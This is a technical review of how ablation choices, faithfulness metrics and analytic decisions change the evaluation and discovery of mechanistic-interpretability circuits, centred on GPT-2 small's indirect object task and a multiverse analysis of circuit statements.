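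Some conclusions about this task hold when the replacement value changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads to find the backup heads, and scored each ranking by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time gave rankings that scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. A method that accounts for how heads compensate for one another scored between 0.941 and 0.974 regardless of the replacement. Much of the sensitivity to the replacement value in this case came from ablating heads one at a time, which is a poor way to find backup heads.

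### How an ablation can give away the answer

The circuit can also outscore the model when the prompts change but the ablation stays the same. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) first repeated the original test on 200 ordinary prompts and got 89.5%, close to the published figure. They then added a remark about the recipient, "Mary was happy", just before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues say the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, so it should fail on these prompts.

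| Times the right name appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 89.5% |
| twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 128.5% |
| three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 258.6% |

These prompts lowered the full model's performance but barely affected the circuit's. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the token positions specified for the circuit. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive intact input only from the second mention of John, because the ablation overwrites their input from every other position, so the circuit doesn't detect that Mary is repeated too. In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divides its attention between the second Mary and the second John, whereas in the circuit it concentrates on John, which is always the wrong answer.

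The specified positions therefore already indicated which name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues did not see this on ordinary prompts, where only one name is repeated, so it doesn't explain the 87%. Their search for circuits on the new prompts also supported the original circuit, since it recovered all the original heads, with some extra edges from the additional tokens.

### Averaging over prompts

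Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing, which gives a ratio of means. Dividing first gives a mean of ratios. Take three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

The ratio of means is

$$\frac{(3+3+1)/3}{(4+4+0.5)/3} = \frac{7}{8.5} \approx 82\%$$

and the mean of ratios is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \frac{3.5}{3} \approx 117\%$$

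The ratio of means and the mean of ratios both average the same three percentages, but with different weights. The ratio of means weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first two prompts count for 47% each and the third for 6%. It measures how much of the model's total preference for the right names the circuit recovers. The mean of ratios weights the three prompts equally and measures the average percentage the circuit recovers per prompt.

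Miller and colleagues call the mean of ratios the more natural measure, but a single prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can outweigh thousands of others. If the full model's logit difference on the third prompt were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the circuit would recover 10,000% of it. The mean of ratios would then be 3,383%, while the ratio of means would be 87%.

A reviewer of the original paper had already raised the issue of averaging. Wang and colleagues replied that averaging is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. This is true, but Miller and colleagues point out that the same does not hold for ratios. In their counterexample, the model's logit differences of 1 and −1 almost cancel, leaving an average of one billionth, while the circuit's logit difference is always 1, so the ratio of means is enormous. GPT-2 small's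 logit differences don't cancel like this on this task, because it prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses a ratio of means, after subtracting the empty circuit's score from both averages.

Neither average shows how closely the circuit matches the model on individual prompts. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is 1 below the model's on two prompts and 0.5 above it on the third. The average absolute gap is 0.83, or 29% of the model's mean logit difference. The gap between the two means is only 0.5, or 18%, because the third prompt partly cancels the other two.

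Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores vary widely between prompts. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers probably result more from small denominators than from the circuit itself. The interquartile range is harder to dismiss because a few extreme values barely affect it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they suggest that choosing a circuit for its average may partly select for errors that balance out.

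In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared the indirect object circuit with the full model on individual prompts. If the two were equivalent, each should have the larger logit difference about half the time. The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%, and the circuit failed. But it was significantly more faithful, measured by squared error on each prompt, than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The researchers could also remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect.

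Comparing whole output distributions gives yet another picture of the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used resample ablation on a million pairs of original and replacement prompts and found a mean KL divergence of 5.15 between model and circuit, with a standard deviation of 1.70 and a maximum of 14.64. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be 5.15 if the model were certain of a word to which the circuit gave a probability of about 0.6%. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts.

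These figures come from a severe test. Wang and colleagues proposed the circuit only to explain how the model chooses between two names, but KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, and the replacement prompts could differ in the object and the place as well as the names. However, a circuit for comparing years, tested in the same way, had a mean KL divergence of only 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

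### The docstring and sports-player circuits

Miller and colleagues tested two other published circuits. One comes from a four-layer model without MLPs and predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers counted how often the right argument received the highest logit, and reported 58% for the circuit and 56% for the full model.

They too had described edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the score was much higher with mean activations than with resampled ones. Scores fell sharply when the test included the circuit only at its specified positions, which suggests that the circuit relies heavily on positions its description leaves out.

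Resampling can lead a circuit to a wrong answer, as the worst docstring prompts show. In seven of the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the replacement activations came from a single prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file", although the word did not appear in the prompt it was completing.

Newer models show the opposite pattern. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, uses resampled activations throughout. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.92. Evidently, a circuit can pass with resampled activations and fail with mean ablation, or the reverse.

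The sports-player circuit in Pythia-2.8B is meant to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to 0% under resample ablation, which replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt. This is below the 33% expected from guessing because the other prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations supply a wrong answer. Resample ablation of the entire model also gives 0%. Mean ablation of the entire model gives about 33%, because averaging removes the information without favouring any sport.

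Miller and colleagues do not count the zero as a refutation, because the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not to describe everything it needs to give the answer. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both means and resampled activations, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit contains the part responsible for recall. This defence is reasonable, but the result shows only that the model needs those components, not whether they are enough.

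Shi and colleagues found that resampling the activations of the indirect object circuit did more damage than resampling those of the entire model. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Whether one ablation is correct

A commenter on the blog post objected that if a question is clear enough, there is a correct ablation for it. Zero ablation, for example, suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The commenter saw mean ablation as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute, and resampling as an approximation to the average behaviour over all possible replacements. If $x$ stands for the circuit's activations, $y$ for the replaced ones and $f$ for the model's output, mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, while the commenter's ideal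 is $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$, but transformers are generally not linear.

Miller and colleagues replied that mean ablation has its own use, because a single resampled activation biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The "file" and sports results support this. They agreed with the larger point, and said it was what they had meant by writing that the ablation determines the task. Zero ablation requires an indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Averages over three-name sentences already supply that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Miller and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on small compiled models whose algorithm is known.

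Another commenter pointed out that averages over ordinary web text would remove the model's expectation of a name about as well as zeros do. Miller and colleagues accepted the correction. "Mean ablation" defines a test only if researchers also specify which prompts they averaged over.

Mahale's analyses of this task show that the same choices also affect which circuit researchers find. When the circuit is already fixed, researchers can directly measure how much their results depend on these choices. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for its own sets of attention heads. It tests each set by removal and by patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will be faithful under every intervention.

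## Which circuit counts as correct

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Search algorithms compare many candidates and keep those that score well, so the ablation used to compute the score affects which circuit they return. Researchers can check whether that circuit is correct only in a network whose workings they already know.

### A compiled model with two right answers

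Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One Tracr model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first MLP and the second head. The MLP marks the x's, and the head averages the marks over the earlier positions. This averaging requires each character's position in the string, which the head receives through a direct connection from the input. The connection also carries each character's identity, which the head doesn't use.

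If a researcher replaces the signal on this connection with the signal from another string, the third character may be a different letter, but it is still third. The output stays the same, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zeros also erases the position, which breaks the computation, so under zero ablation the connection is part of the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues (2023) used this model to test three ways of finding circuits automatically. Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation barely changes the result. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts can be removed while keeping the output close to the full model's. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each component would matter. All three methods used resample ablation or an approximation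 of it, but Conmy and colleagues graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. That circuit includes the position-only connection, which resampling cannot detect, so no method recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second Tracr model.

But Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods, which may account for some of the improvement in those methods. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring originally ablated whole components and then kept every connection between two important ones, even connections that did nothing. The changed versions ablate single connections. ACDC already did this, so its perfect score is the clearest evidence that the grading was at fault.

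Whether finding a character's position is part of computing a proportion depends on what the researcher wants to explain. As on the indirect object task, the choice of ablation determines whether the circuit includes that step. Miller and colleagues therefore warn that a discovery method can look bad only because the people who found the "true" circuit used a different ablation.

### The constant that does the least damage

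Optimal ablation offers a principled way to choose the replacement value. For a component $A$, Li and Janson look for the constant with the lowest expected loss, measured as the KL divergence from the full model's output:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(x; A \leftarrow a)\big)\right]$$

No ablation whose replacement value is independent of the prompt can do less damage than always using $a^*$, the constant that minimizes the expected loss $g(a)$. A prompt-independent ablation draws $a$ from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of $g(a)$ over that distribution, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. This proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation.

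Li and Janson illustrate spoofing with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If a researcher replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the KL divergence is infinite. If the researcher instead uses a constant that leaves the classifier undecided between the labels, the divergence is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

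Optimal ablation evaluates a circuit by replacing everything outside it with constants fitted by gradient descent. At a size of 1,000 edges, the best circuits found for the indirect object task had 88% less loss under optimal ablation than under resampling, and 62% less than under mean ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looked much better under optimal ablation. An automatic search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the manual one under the other ablations, whereas the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less under optimal ablation. For the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, the corresponding figures were 70 to 84% and 42%.

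Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because researchers who studied the mechanism closely have arguably captured its important parts. This argument is somewhat circular, since the score is supposed to test whether the manual circuit is good.

Fitted constants could also train the network to do the task by some other route. To test this, Li and Janson drew random circuits of 400 to 500 edges for the indirect object task. These circuits had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.18 for an optimised circuit, so the constants do not make just any circuit work. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may still activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task.

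Optimal ablation removes the choice between zeros, means and resampled values, but the researcher still has to choose the loss and the prompts used to optimize the constant, and how many constants to fit. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for most token positions when they ablated single components, but used one constant per component for all positions when they tested circuits. In the Tracr model, separate constants would preserve the position of each character, so the disputed connection would stay outside the circuit. A single constant would erase the position, so the circuit would have to include the connection. The two versions of optimal ablation would therefore disagree in the same way as resampling and zero ablation.

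Better constants also do not guarantee that a circuit gives the same answers as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measured how often circuits agreed with the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Fitted constants improved agreement on both kinds of prompt for some docstring circuits, but large gaps remained on the indirect object task.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

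In the Tracr example, two ablations give different results for a single connection. A more practical question is whether a faithfulness score can identify the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither could score better by keeping more of the model. They varied the replacement value and kept the other ablation choices fixed.

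They started with published circuits for four language-model tasks: indirect objects, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms. They also used ten small networks from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks built to contain a known circuit. To make rival circuits, they replaced some of a circuit's parts, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, with the same number from outside it.

Each circuit $S$ then received two numbers. The faithfulness score $F$ was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, averaged over 100 validation prompts, so that higher was better. The second number, $Q$, came from 100 other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For a task with one answer per prompt, it is

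$$Q(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_S(x) = \hat{y}_M(x)\}\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_S$ and $\hat{y}_M$ are the answers of the circuit and the model, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when they match and zero otherwise. On Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of answers that named a later year. Geng and colleagues computed $F$ with resample, mean and zero ablation in turn but always computed $Q$ with resampling, using activations from three other prompts for each test prompt.

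They count a pair as misranked by the score when the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$. Ties do not count as misrankings but are included in the total number of pairs, so a score that ordered circuits at random would misrank at most about half of the pairs.

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with logit difference and with probability difference, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked on two of the tasks.

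| Pairs | Score | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two edited circuits | KL divergence | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| | Logit difference | 9.2 | 11.1 | 24.6 |
| | Probability difference | 2.7 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| Indirect objects, published and edited circuit | KL divergence | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| | Logit difference | 2.2 | 5.0 | 78.9 |
| | Probability difference | 2.2 | 3.9 | 79.4 |

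On Greater-Than, KL divergence under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher score had a $Q$ that averaged 25.5 percentage points lower.

The comparison between the published indirect object circuit and its edited rivals gave the opposite result. With KL divergence, mean ablation misranked far more pairs than zero ablation. Most of these errors involved rivals in which Geng and colleagues had replaced 5 or 10% of the circuit, and none involved rivals with half or more replaced. With either of the other two scores, zero ablation did much worse, so which ablation is safer for this task depends on the score.

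Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that real discovery methods had produced. They ran four methods 30 times on each task. The methods were ACDC, a version of subnetwork probing for edges, and two versions of edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. Each pair of circuits they compared came from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, KL divergence under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Across all methods, the rate was 18.0% under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

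The 959 pairs misranked under resampling had a median gap in $Q$ of 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 had a gap of 5 points or more. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations, a task with one answer per prompt yields 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Some of these pairs would probably change order with a new set of test prompts. Sampling noise is a less plausible explanation for the zero-ablation errors, since 506 of 2,192 had a gap of at least 5 points.

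### When three scores agree on the wrong circuit

Even if we accept a ranking only when several scores support it, the ranking can still favour the circuit with the lower $Q$. Geng and colleagues counted how often KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured that circuit. Among edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, this happened in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons across the three ablations, and the gap was at least 5 points in 2,378 of these. Among circuits from discovery methods, it happened in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and the gap was at least 5 points in 144 of these.

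Checking all three scores still helps. KL divergence alone misranked 17.8% of the comparisons between edited circuits, whereas all three scores were wrong together in 3.8%. For the discovered circuits, the figures were 29.0% and 8.5%. But the scores are not independent, because Geng and colleagues computed them from the same ablated runs. If the ablation distorts a circuit's output, it can affect all three.

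### Whether the test is independent of resampling

The criterion $Q$ is a summary statistic that depends on resampling. If zero ablation and resampling rank two circuits differently, Geng and colleagues count zero ablation as wrong by definition. A researcher who computed $Q$ with zero ablation might find that resampling had the high error rate. The 53.4% error rate on Greater-Than is therefore evidence that the two ablations disagree, not of which one is right.

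Geng and colleagues defend $Q$ by noting that the known circuits in InterpBench score between 97.3% and 100% on it, and the published indirect object circuit scores 99%. Agreement also generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. But the published docstring circuit scores only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that scored higher on average. Either the published docstring circuit is poor or $Q$ is a poor test of it.

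InterpBench partly avoids the problem because its networks were built to contain known circuits. In one network, KL divergence under zero ablation ranked the true circuit below a scrambled circuit with worse $Q$ in 129 of 180 comparisons. The average gap in $Q$ was 61 points. Such frequent misranking makes the score hard to defend, even for someone who doubts $Q$.

When both $F$ and $Q$ used resampling, the misranking rate among edited circuits for the four language-model tasks was still between 4.4% and 7.8%. A difference between ablations cannot explain these cases. They can arise because $F$ and $Q$ are computed on different prompts, or because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution while $Q$ depends only on the answer. Even a slight change in probabilities can alter the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a much larger change can leave it the same. Geng and colleagues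 accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so their results concern behaviour.

### Restoring some of the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unfamiliar inputs. One circuit may score higher than another because these inputs disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

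To test this explanation, they chose 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment that differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points and that KL divergence misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the ablated connections and checked whether the better circuit now had the higher score. For each pair, they tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from about 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to about 5%. They counted a reversal only if the same selection produced it on both sets of prompts.

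They reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring 17 connections into a single component. These rankings evidently depend on the signals the circuit receives from outside, sometimes on very few of them.

The experiment is weaker evidence that restoration corrects errors. With up to 50 attempts per pair, a search could often succeed even if restoration only reshuffled the rankings. If each attempt had an even chance of reversing the order, ten attempts would include at least one reversal 99.9% of the time. Checking the selection on held-out prompts rules out reversals specific to the validation prompts, but a reshuffled ranking could also carry over to new prompts. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often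 it ranked the worse circuit higher. Geng and colleagues did not report this control and say they did not compare their selections with matched random ones.

They do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself. The 96 reversals make context distortion a credible cause of misranking, but they do not show how much of the misranking across all pairs it causes.

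### Two scores in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A benchmark that compares discovery methods has to settle these choices by convention. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues pair every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, whose activations replace the original prompt's activations outside the circuit. They acknowledge that this pairing largely defines the task.

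The benchmark scores a discovery method on a series of circuits rather than on one. Most methods rank edges by importance, so a researcher can get a circuit of any size by moving the cut-off. Mueller and colleagues compute the faithfulness $f$ of ten circuits that contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. As before, $f$ is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. From the curve through these values they calculate two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

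$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD close to zero.

Suppose one method's circuits recover 120% of the model's logit difference at every size and another's recover 90%, ignoring the full-size circuit, which always recovers 100%. The first method scores better on CPR (1.2 against 0.9), but the second scores better on CMD (0.1 against 0.2, where lower is better) because its logit differences are closer to the model's. A method can raise its CPR by finding components that help with the task, even if the resulting circuit outperforms the model. CMD penalises any departure from the model's performance, so a good score may require including components that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR to researchers who want to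 know what promotes a behaviour, and CMD to those who want to explain the whole algorithm, including its undesirable parts.

However, correctly identifying a harmful component can worsen a method's CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the method will rank a strongly harmful component highly. The component then enters the small circuits, perhaps before the helpful components that offset it in the full model, which lowers $f$ and worsens CMD.

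Both formulas also give large circuits most of the weight. Seven of the ten tested circuit sizes are at most 10% of the model, but that range covers only a tenth of the horizontal axis, while the range from 50% to 100% covers half. The 1,000-edge circuits that Li and Janson compared contain about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small, so a method could find much better circuits of that size and barely improve either score.

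The same method can still rank first on both scores. In a competition based on the benchmark, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined edge attribution patching methods with a method that learns which edges to prune, and the combination had the highest CPR and the lowest CMD on the leaderboard.

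## One task analysed in thousands of defensible ways

The experiments above changed one or two analytic choices at a time. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every reasonable combination of choices to show how much the conclusion varies. Mahale applied it to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Psychology went through a crisis of confidence in the early 2010s, after revelations of questionable research practices, implausible findings and low rates of replication. Part of the problem was researchers' freedom in analysing data. They decide whom to exclude, how to group answers and which variables to combine, and they usually report only one set of decisions. Short et al. (2026) explain in *Multicurious* that each decision implies further tests that the researchers never ran and rarely correct for, which makes false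 positives more likely.

In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running the same analysis on every data set that reasonable processing decisions could produce. They tried this on a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide, for example, which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. Steegen et al. took alternative choices from the same research group's other papers where they could and built 120 data sets. The effect was significant at the 0.05 level in only seven of them.

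Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, introduced a related way to display such results. They call each complete set of choices a specification. According to Method Atlas' *Specification Curve*, the standard plot has an upper panel that shows the estimates sorted from smallest to largest and a lower panel that marks the choices behind each one. If all the large estimates share a choice, the reader can see it at once. Researchers often add significance tests across the specifications. Mahale uses the plot but not the tests, because the specifications form a designed grid and not an independent sample.

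### Turning a circuit into a statement

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider files a circuit as part of this documentation, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale tested whether this would happen, using only options from published implementations.

| Choice | Options | What it determines |
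|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | the quantity used to rate edges |
| Ablation | 7 | the replacement value |
| Corruption | 4 | the altered prompts that some ablations use |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | how to score a circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | the score a circuit must reach |
| Prompt variant | 2 | the form of the sentences |
| Seed | 5 | the sample of prompts |

Only five of the ablations use altered prompts, so there are 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Combining these with the objectives, prompt variants and seeds gives 1,540 circuit searches. Each search has 12 combinations of metric and threshold, for a total of 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840. Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each outcome.

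In 8,279 of these specifications, no circuit met the threshold, so they were discarded. The discard rate ranged from 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, to 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. It was 63.0% for KL divergence and 67.9% for logit difference. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the 7,561 remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

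A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because variation in its wording would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

### How often the statement changes

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, it is

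$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose three of five specifications point to early layers and two to late layers. Of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 agree and 12 disagree, so the flip rate is 12/20, or 60%. With nine possible statements, the rate can't go much above 8/9, or 89%.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%, above the preregistered 20% threshold for a serious problem. The table shows the percentage of specifications that led to each statement.

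| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3 | 0.5 | 41.1 | 47.9 |
| Middle layers | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Late layers | 28.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 43.6 |

The most common statement accounts for 41.1% of the specifications. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications support it, or 95% under the strictest version of the rule.

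Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, but they also describe circuits of very different sizes. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 60% of the specifications gave a circuit at one of those two extremes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which, judging by the counts, must be "early layers, distributed". These make up two thirds of the circuits described that way. Both statements could be true of a single ranking of edges if the ten most important edges were in late layers and most of the top 10,000 were in early ones.

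Size also limits how much circuits can overlap. The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 4%, and the mean was 14%. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Based on the number of circuits of each size, the difference in size alone keeps the overlap at or below 4% in 47% of all pairs. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size use the same edges.

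### Fixing one choice at a time

To see which choice matters most, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of specifications that share a given choice.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4 | 13.8 |
| Ablation | 70.1 | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7 | 2.5 |
| Corruption | 70.9 | 2.2 |
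| Prompt variant | 72.3 | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1 | 0.1 |

Agreeing on a metric helps most, but the statement is still more likely to change than not. The 59.4% figure mostly describes one metric, comprehensiveness, which accounts for 77% of the pairs that share a metric because so many specifications with the other metrics dropped out.

The small reduction for the seed means that using the same sample of prompts hardly helps when two analysts differ in everything else. A new sample could still change the statement.

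The metric has little effect on circuit size. Mahale attributed 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size to particular combinations of ablation and corruption, 4.4% to ablation alone and only 0.7% to the metric. This is puzzling at first, because the metric is used only after the search has rated the edges, to help determine how many to keep.

This is partly because variance depends on how much the circuit's size changes, while the flip rate depends on whether the label changes. Suppose the label changes somewhere between 500 and 1,000 edges. Switching the metric might change the label by moving a circuit from 500 to 1,000 edges, which raises the base-10 logarithm of its size by only 0.3. Switching the ablation might move it from 1,000 to 10,000 edges, which raises the logarithm by 1 but leaves the label the same.

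The discarded specifications may also contribute. If the discarded combinations of ablation and corruption differ by metric, then specifications that share a metric are also more alike in those other choices. This similarity would count towards the metric's effect in the flip rate, but towards the effects of ablation and corruption in the variance calculation. Mahale does not separate these explanations. Either way, a standards body that looked only at circuit size would standardise the ablation, which reduces the flip rate by just three points.

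### Holding circuit size fixed

If the statement includes only the layers and not the size, the flip rate falls from 73.2% to 57.3%. If Mahale also compares only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate falls to 27.1%. That remaining 27.1% is the study's best evidence of a real contradiction, because these disagreements are all about where circuits of equal size lie.

With the size label included but size held fixed, the flip rate is similar, at 27.5%. This average includes the circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. The flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every smaller size, and the average without the two largest sizes is 45%.

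Agreement among the largest circuits isn't necessarily a sign of reliability. Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes and found that those with 1,000 edges or more also led to a single statement, since they touch all 156 heads and MLPs. This complicates the comparison between discovered and random circuits:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits (%) | Random circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|
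| All | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Same size | 27.5 | 42.3 |

Discovered circuits are more stable on average than random ones of the same size, so the searches do find something about the model. The advantage comes from small circuits. Among circuits of 10 edges, the flip rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones, but at 500 to 2,000 edges the random circuits were more stable. Random circuits also appear more stable over all pairs, because 45% of the circuits in each set have at least 1,000 edges, and all the random ones of that size agree automatically.

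### The labels and the scope of the study

The program that produces the statements is also an analytic choice. Mahale varied the boundaries between the size labels, and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. A simpler statement, written for a person affected by an automated decision, describes which part of the input matters. It has only two possible answers, but it still changed in 39.5% of pairs.

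Even with these checks, labels can exaggerate small differences. A circuit divided almost equally between early and late layers could change its label after losing a few edges. The overlap score between the two versions would fall only slightly, but the flip rate would count the change as a complete disagreement.

Adding other defensible choices, such as optimal ablation, could lower the measured flip rate, because the new specifications could support the most common statement. The measured rate therefore isn't necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale describes it as one because the software did not include those choices. The flip rate also counts every specification equally, although some researchers might defend one ablation far more strongly than another.

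The results cover only one model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Variation from one set of prompts to another

Méloux and colleagues studied a narrower range of choices on more models and tasks. They treat circuit discovery as a problem of statistical estimation. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the change in the output on prompt $x$ when edge $e$ carries its value from prompt $x'$. The importance of the edge for the task is the average over all the pairs of prompts that the task could include:

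$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[S(e, x, x')\right]$$

A sample of prompts only estimates this average. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for exact effects, but often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean. An error of that size can change whether an edge near the cut-off is included in the circuit, but matters little for edges far from it.

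Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on circuits by sampling the original prompts with replacement to make 100 data sets and searching for a circuit in each. They repeated this with newly generated data sets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap between circuits for the indirect object task.

| Model | Resampled prompts | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
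| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
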